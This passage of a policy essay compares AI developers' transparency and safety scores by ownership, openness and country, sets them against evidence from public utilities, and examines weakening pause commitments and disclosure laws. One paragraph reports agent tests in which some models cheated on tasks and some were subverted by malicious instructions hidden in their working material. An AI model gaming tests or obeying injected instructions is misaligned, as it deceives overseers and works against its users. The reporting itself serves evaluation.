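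### What the two indexes measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of the questions, 34 cover what went into the company's main model, such as data and computing, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. A company earns a point for each adequate disclosure, even if the facts are unflattering. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised their scores by about ten points on average.

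Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and they averaged 54 points. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, and those companies averaged 25. Open companies may be more willing to cooperate, but the score also partly measures how much work a company put into the index.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is 4.0. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims or see how well they protect their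 model weights. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so grades depend partly on whether companies agree with the institute.

| Developer | Ownership when scored | Country | Main model's weights in 2025 | Transparency, out of 100 | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
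| IBM | Listed | US | Open | 95 | – |
| Writer | Private | US | Closed | 72 | – |
| AI21 Labs | Private | Israel | Open | 66 | – |
| Anthropic | Private, public benefit corporation | US | Closed | 46 | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | Listed | US | Closed | 41 | C (2.01) |
| Amazon | Listed | US | Closed | 39 | – |
| OpenAI | Private, controlled by a charity | US | Closed | 35 | C (2.28) |
| DeepSeek | Private | China | Open | 32 | F (0.47) |
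| Meta | Listed | US | Open | 31 | D+ (1.32) |
| Alibaba | Listed | China | Open | 26 | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | Private | France | Closed | 18 | F (0.33) |
| Midjourney | Private | US | Closed | 14 | – |
| xAI | Private | US | Closed | 14 | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | Listed | China | Open | – | D- (0.88) |

The safety index grades only Google's DeepMind division and Alibaba's cloud division. Anthropic has since joined the stock market.

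### Which differences between companies matter

Listed companies averaged 46 points for transparency, and private ones averaged 37. Without IBM, the listed average falls to 34, below the private average. On the safety index, the four listed companies averaged 1.27 and the five private ones 1.28.

Developers with open weights averaged 50 points for transparency, and the others averaged 35. This gap could be due to chance, since randomly splitting the same 13 companies into groups of five and eight would often produce one as large (the standard deviation of such gaps is about 14 points). Publishing weights also earns a point directly and makes some other facts about the model hard to hide. IBM and AI21 Labs raise the open-weights average, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average only 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included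 the full recipe for its training data.

Small companies are near both ends of the transparency ranking. Writer and AI21 Labs are second and third, while Mistral and Midjourney are near the bottom. The safety index leaves out most small developers, so it cannot show whether start-ups with powerful models are usually more or less careful than Google.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two public benefit corporations, averaged about 41 points for transparency, the same as the other companies. They scored much higher on safety, averaging 2.47 against 0.93 for the other seven. But Google DeepMind, part of an ordinary listed company, scored nearly as well as OpenAI. Founders who worry about AI may also be more likely to choose an unusual legal form and to hire safety researchers, so the legal form itself may not explain the higher safety scores. OpenAI is the only company in either index controlled by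 a charity, so the indexes provide little evidence about how such control affects a developer.

American companies averaged 43 points for transparency, against 29 for DeepSeek and Alibaba. On safety, the five American companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, although xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba. All three Chinese companies publish weights, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of being Chinese from that of releasing open models. Both indexes rely mainly on public documents, which favours companies that publish information over those that report privately to a government.

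A company's products and customers seem to matter more for transparency than its ownership. The four companies that mainly sell AI to businesses averaged 68 points, while the other nine averaged 29. Grouping the companies at random would rarely produce a gap this large. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. However, comparing 13 companies in enough ways will eventually turn up a large gap by chance, and Amazon, one of the four business-focused companies, scored only 39.

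Changes over time also suggest that ownership is not the main cause. Neither Meta nor Mistral changed owners, but Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 in a year and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Some of the fall is due to harder indicators, since 55 of the 100 were new. But IBM and Writer improved on the same indicators, and Meta had published no technical report for its main model, Llama 4.

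Neither index mainly measures how models behave, which can vary greatly within one company. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises results that the testing company Gray Swan published in December 2026 for models acting as agents. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of one set of tests, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. Open-weight models generally did worse, and attacks on one Nvidia model succeeded 94.3% of the time. A regulator could therefore easily misjudge a Google model by relying on the company's ownership, or even on the results of another Google model.

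### Public and private owners outside AI

Neither index covers a government laboratory, but much larger samples are available from other industries. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities that do the same work under the same American environmental laws. The data cover 3,102 power plants (11% publicly owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18%) under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities (89%) under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

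The researchers estimated the effect of public ownership while controlling for factors including past violations, local poverty and unemployment, state, and year.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals: any violation of air rules during the year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Power plants and hospitals: high-priority violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
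| Water utilities: health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water utilities: failures to test or report properly | 29% more | Yes |
| Power plants and hospitals: punished after a violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Power plants and hospitals: fined as part of the punishment | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Water utilities: formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely | No |

These percentages are relative, and the absolute differences are smaller. About 11% of power plants and hospitals broke some air rule in a given year, so 9% more is only about one percentage point. When the researchers included every kind of large air polluter, public facilities still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

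Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A public manager who needs money for new equipment has to persuade politicians or voters, while a private one can more easily raise prices. Regulators also have less power to punish public bodies. The public pays any fine on a public utility, and the Environmental Protection Agency could not realistically shut down the US Navy. Public bodies can also ask legislators for exemptions. The federal Tennessee Valley Authority won one to complete a dam after losing in court.

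The duty to test water and report the results is the closest to a transparency duty for AI, and it is where public owners did worst compared with private ones. A national AI laboratory might have plenty of money, so the difficulty of raising funds may not apply. But it would probably have more political influence than a water utility, and a regulator would find it even harder to close. This gives good reason to doubt that public ownership can replace outside inspection, but weaker reason to keep AI in private hands. Konisky himself warned that privatisation can reduce accountability, and suggested giving public bodies stronger incentives and more help to comply, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

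Research on other kinds of owner is mixed. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster studied American companies' greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. They found that independent private companies polluted less than listed ones and were less likely to incur environmental penalties, but private companies backed by investment firms did no better than listed ones. Most AI start-ups depend on outside investors, so they are probably more like the investor-backed companies than the independent ones.

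Charities have a better record in nursing homes. In 2009, Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies comparing non-profit and for-profit homes. All the significant differences in quality favoured non-profits in 40 of the studies, and favoured for-profits in only three. Nursing homes resemble AI developers in one important way, since customers of both find it hard to judge the quality of what they are getting. But unlike some AI developers, a charity that runs a nursing home isn't usually competing with a company as large as Google.

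### Whether commitments last

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a policy of considering a pause, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

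OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. It said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first check that the risks had changed and would announce the decision. Google's first safety framework, in 2024, allowed for putting a model on hold if safeguards were not ready. Google later argued that one company's precautions do much less good if others do not adopt them. The Future of Life Institute considers Google's earlier pause commitments effectively void, and its reviewers say Meta has retreated too.

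These four companies are a public benefit corporation with a special trust, a company controlled by a charity, and two ordinary listed companies. Their reasons for changing their commitments resemble Musk's argument to the governors in 2017 that competition keeps any firm from slowing down alone. If that pressure is strong enough to change commitments at all four, a law that exempted companies with the right legal form would rely on a safeguard that has not protected those commitments so far.

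Anthropic's decision is defensible. A company that no longer believes in a promise does better to withdraw it openly than to keep it on paper and ignore it. Anthropic's new policy also provides for outside reviews of its risk reports, and the institute's reviewers still gave Anthropic their highest grade for safety frameworks, a B-. But one of them judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If every company may lower its standards when a rival does, one careless company can give all the others permission to lower theirs.

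In the same month that Anthropic dropped the pause promise, it kept its limits on military use and lost its federal customers as a result. This suggests that leaders keep some commitments even under heavy pressure, but outsiders would have had trouble predicting which ones.

In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each set the condition that other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute objects that the proposals do not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's findings suggest that voluntary protections are eroding before governments have put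 a lasting alternative in place.

### Musk's demand and xAI's record

Musk kept supporting regulation for some years after his 2020 demand. In August 2024 he said California should probably pass SB 1047, although it could have applied to his own AI company, xAI. By July 2026 he preferred that rival laboratories review each other's models.

Rivals have the necessary expertise and a reason to look hard for faults, but they also have reasons to exaggerate what they find, or to go easy on each other and expect the same in return. A start-up would need a good review from the companies it hoped to overtake. The scheme would also give the public none of the openness Musk had asked of OpenAI unless it required publication.

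xAI has itself been less open than OpenAI. It scored 14 for transparency to OpenAI's 35, and earned no points in the index's categories for how companies acquire data and assess risks. In 2026 it failed to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time, and reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI also started as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, but had given up that status by May 2024.

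At the end of December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use to train generative AI. The summary must cover where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. The law has no exemption for small developers, so it is one of the few AI laws that come close to covering every developer. xAI argued that the law would force it to give away trade secrets without compensation and violated its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, but did not finally decide whether it is constitutional.

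Someone can consistently want safety rules and object to publishing details of training data, because those details bear more on copyright than on catastrophe. xAI made a similar distinction when it signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code. But when Musk said in 2020 that OpenAI should be more open, he made no exception for trade secrets, which OpenAI could also have cited. His case is a reason to write duties that do not depend on a leader's stated views, even when those views favour regulation.

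### Whether disclosure laws change what developers do

Companies have become less willing to answer researchers' voluntary requests for information. For the 2024 transparency index, 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report. In 2025 only 30% did, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The 2024 request led the companies that took part to publish new information on an average of about 17 indicators each.

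The effect of the new laws is harder to judge. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, too late to affect the 2025 transparency scores. The safety index, whose evidence runs to early June 2026, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the laws helped make the frameworks fuller, but SB 53 did not prompt the companies to start writing them, since all five had published some kind of framework before California passed it. Meta and xAI published their first versions in February 2025, the deadline in a voluntary agreement made in Seoul the year before.

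Meta and xAI are the most useful cases because both had disclosed little. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the safety index, and the index's reviewers praised the greater detail in its framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers found that its framework did not link dangerous test results to release decisions, and that no body had the authority to enforce it. The same law applied to both companies, so a duty to publish a framework does not by itself make a company take it seriously.

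The four companies without a published framework were DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Z.ai's revenue is far below California's threshold for requiring one. Mistral signed the EU's code, which calls for a framework intended mainly for the European Commission to read. The public cannot tell from Mistral's F whether the company has given the Commission a good framework, a poor one or none.

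Companies that had signed at least part of the EU's code averaged 45 points for transparency, compared with 34 for those that had signed none of it. Random grouping often produces gaps of this size too, and more open companies may have been more willing to sign. Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped to write the code, think it had little effect on the 2025 scores, but they do see its influence on the content of disclosures. For example, Google's framework now mentions harmful manipulation, which the code lists as a systemic risk. The Commission could not fine companies until August 2026, after both indexes had gathered their evidence, so the next editions will be a better test of the code's effect.

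Drinking water provides stronger evidence that mandatory disclosure can change behavior. From the late 1990s, American utilities had to report each year on what was in their water, and those serving more than 10,000 people generally had to mail the report to their customers. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied violations by 517 Massachusetts water suppliers between 1990 and 2003. They estimated that the mailing requirement cut the larger utilities' total violations by 30% to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

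A water report lists each contaminant beside its legal limit, so customers can see whether the utility has exceeded any of them. SB 53 sets no common limit for AI, and the safety index's reviewers complain that companies rarely quantify the level of risk that would make them act. A customer who read two AI developers' frameworks would find it much harder to tell which developer was breaking its own rules.
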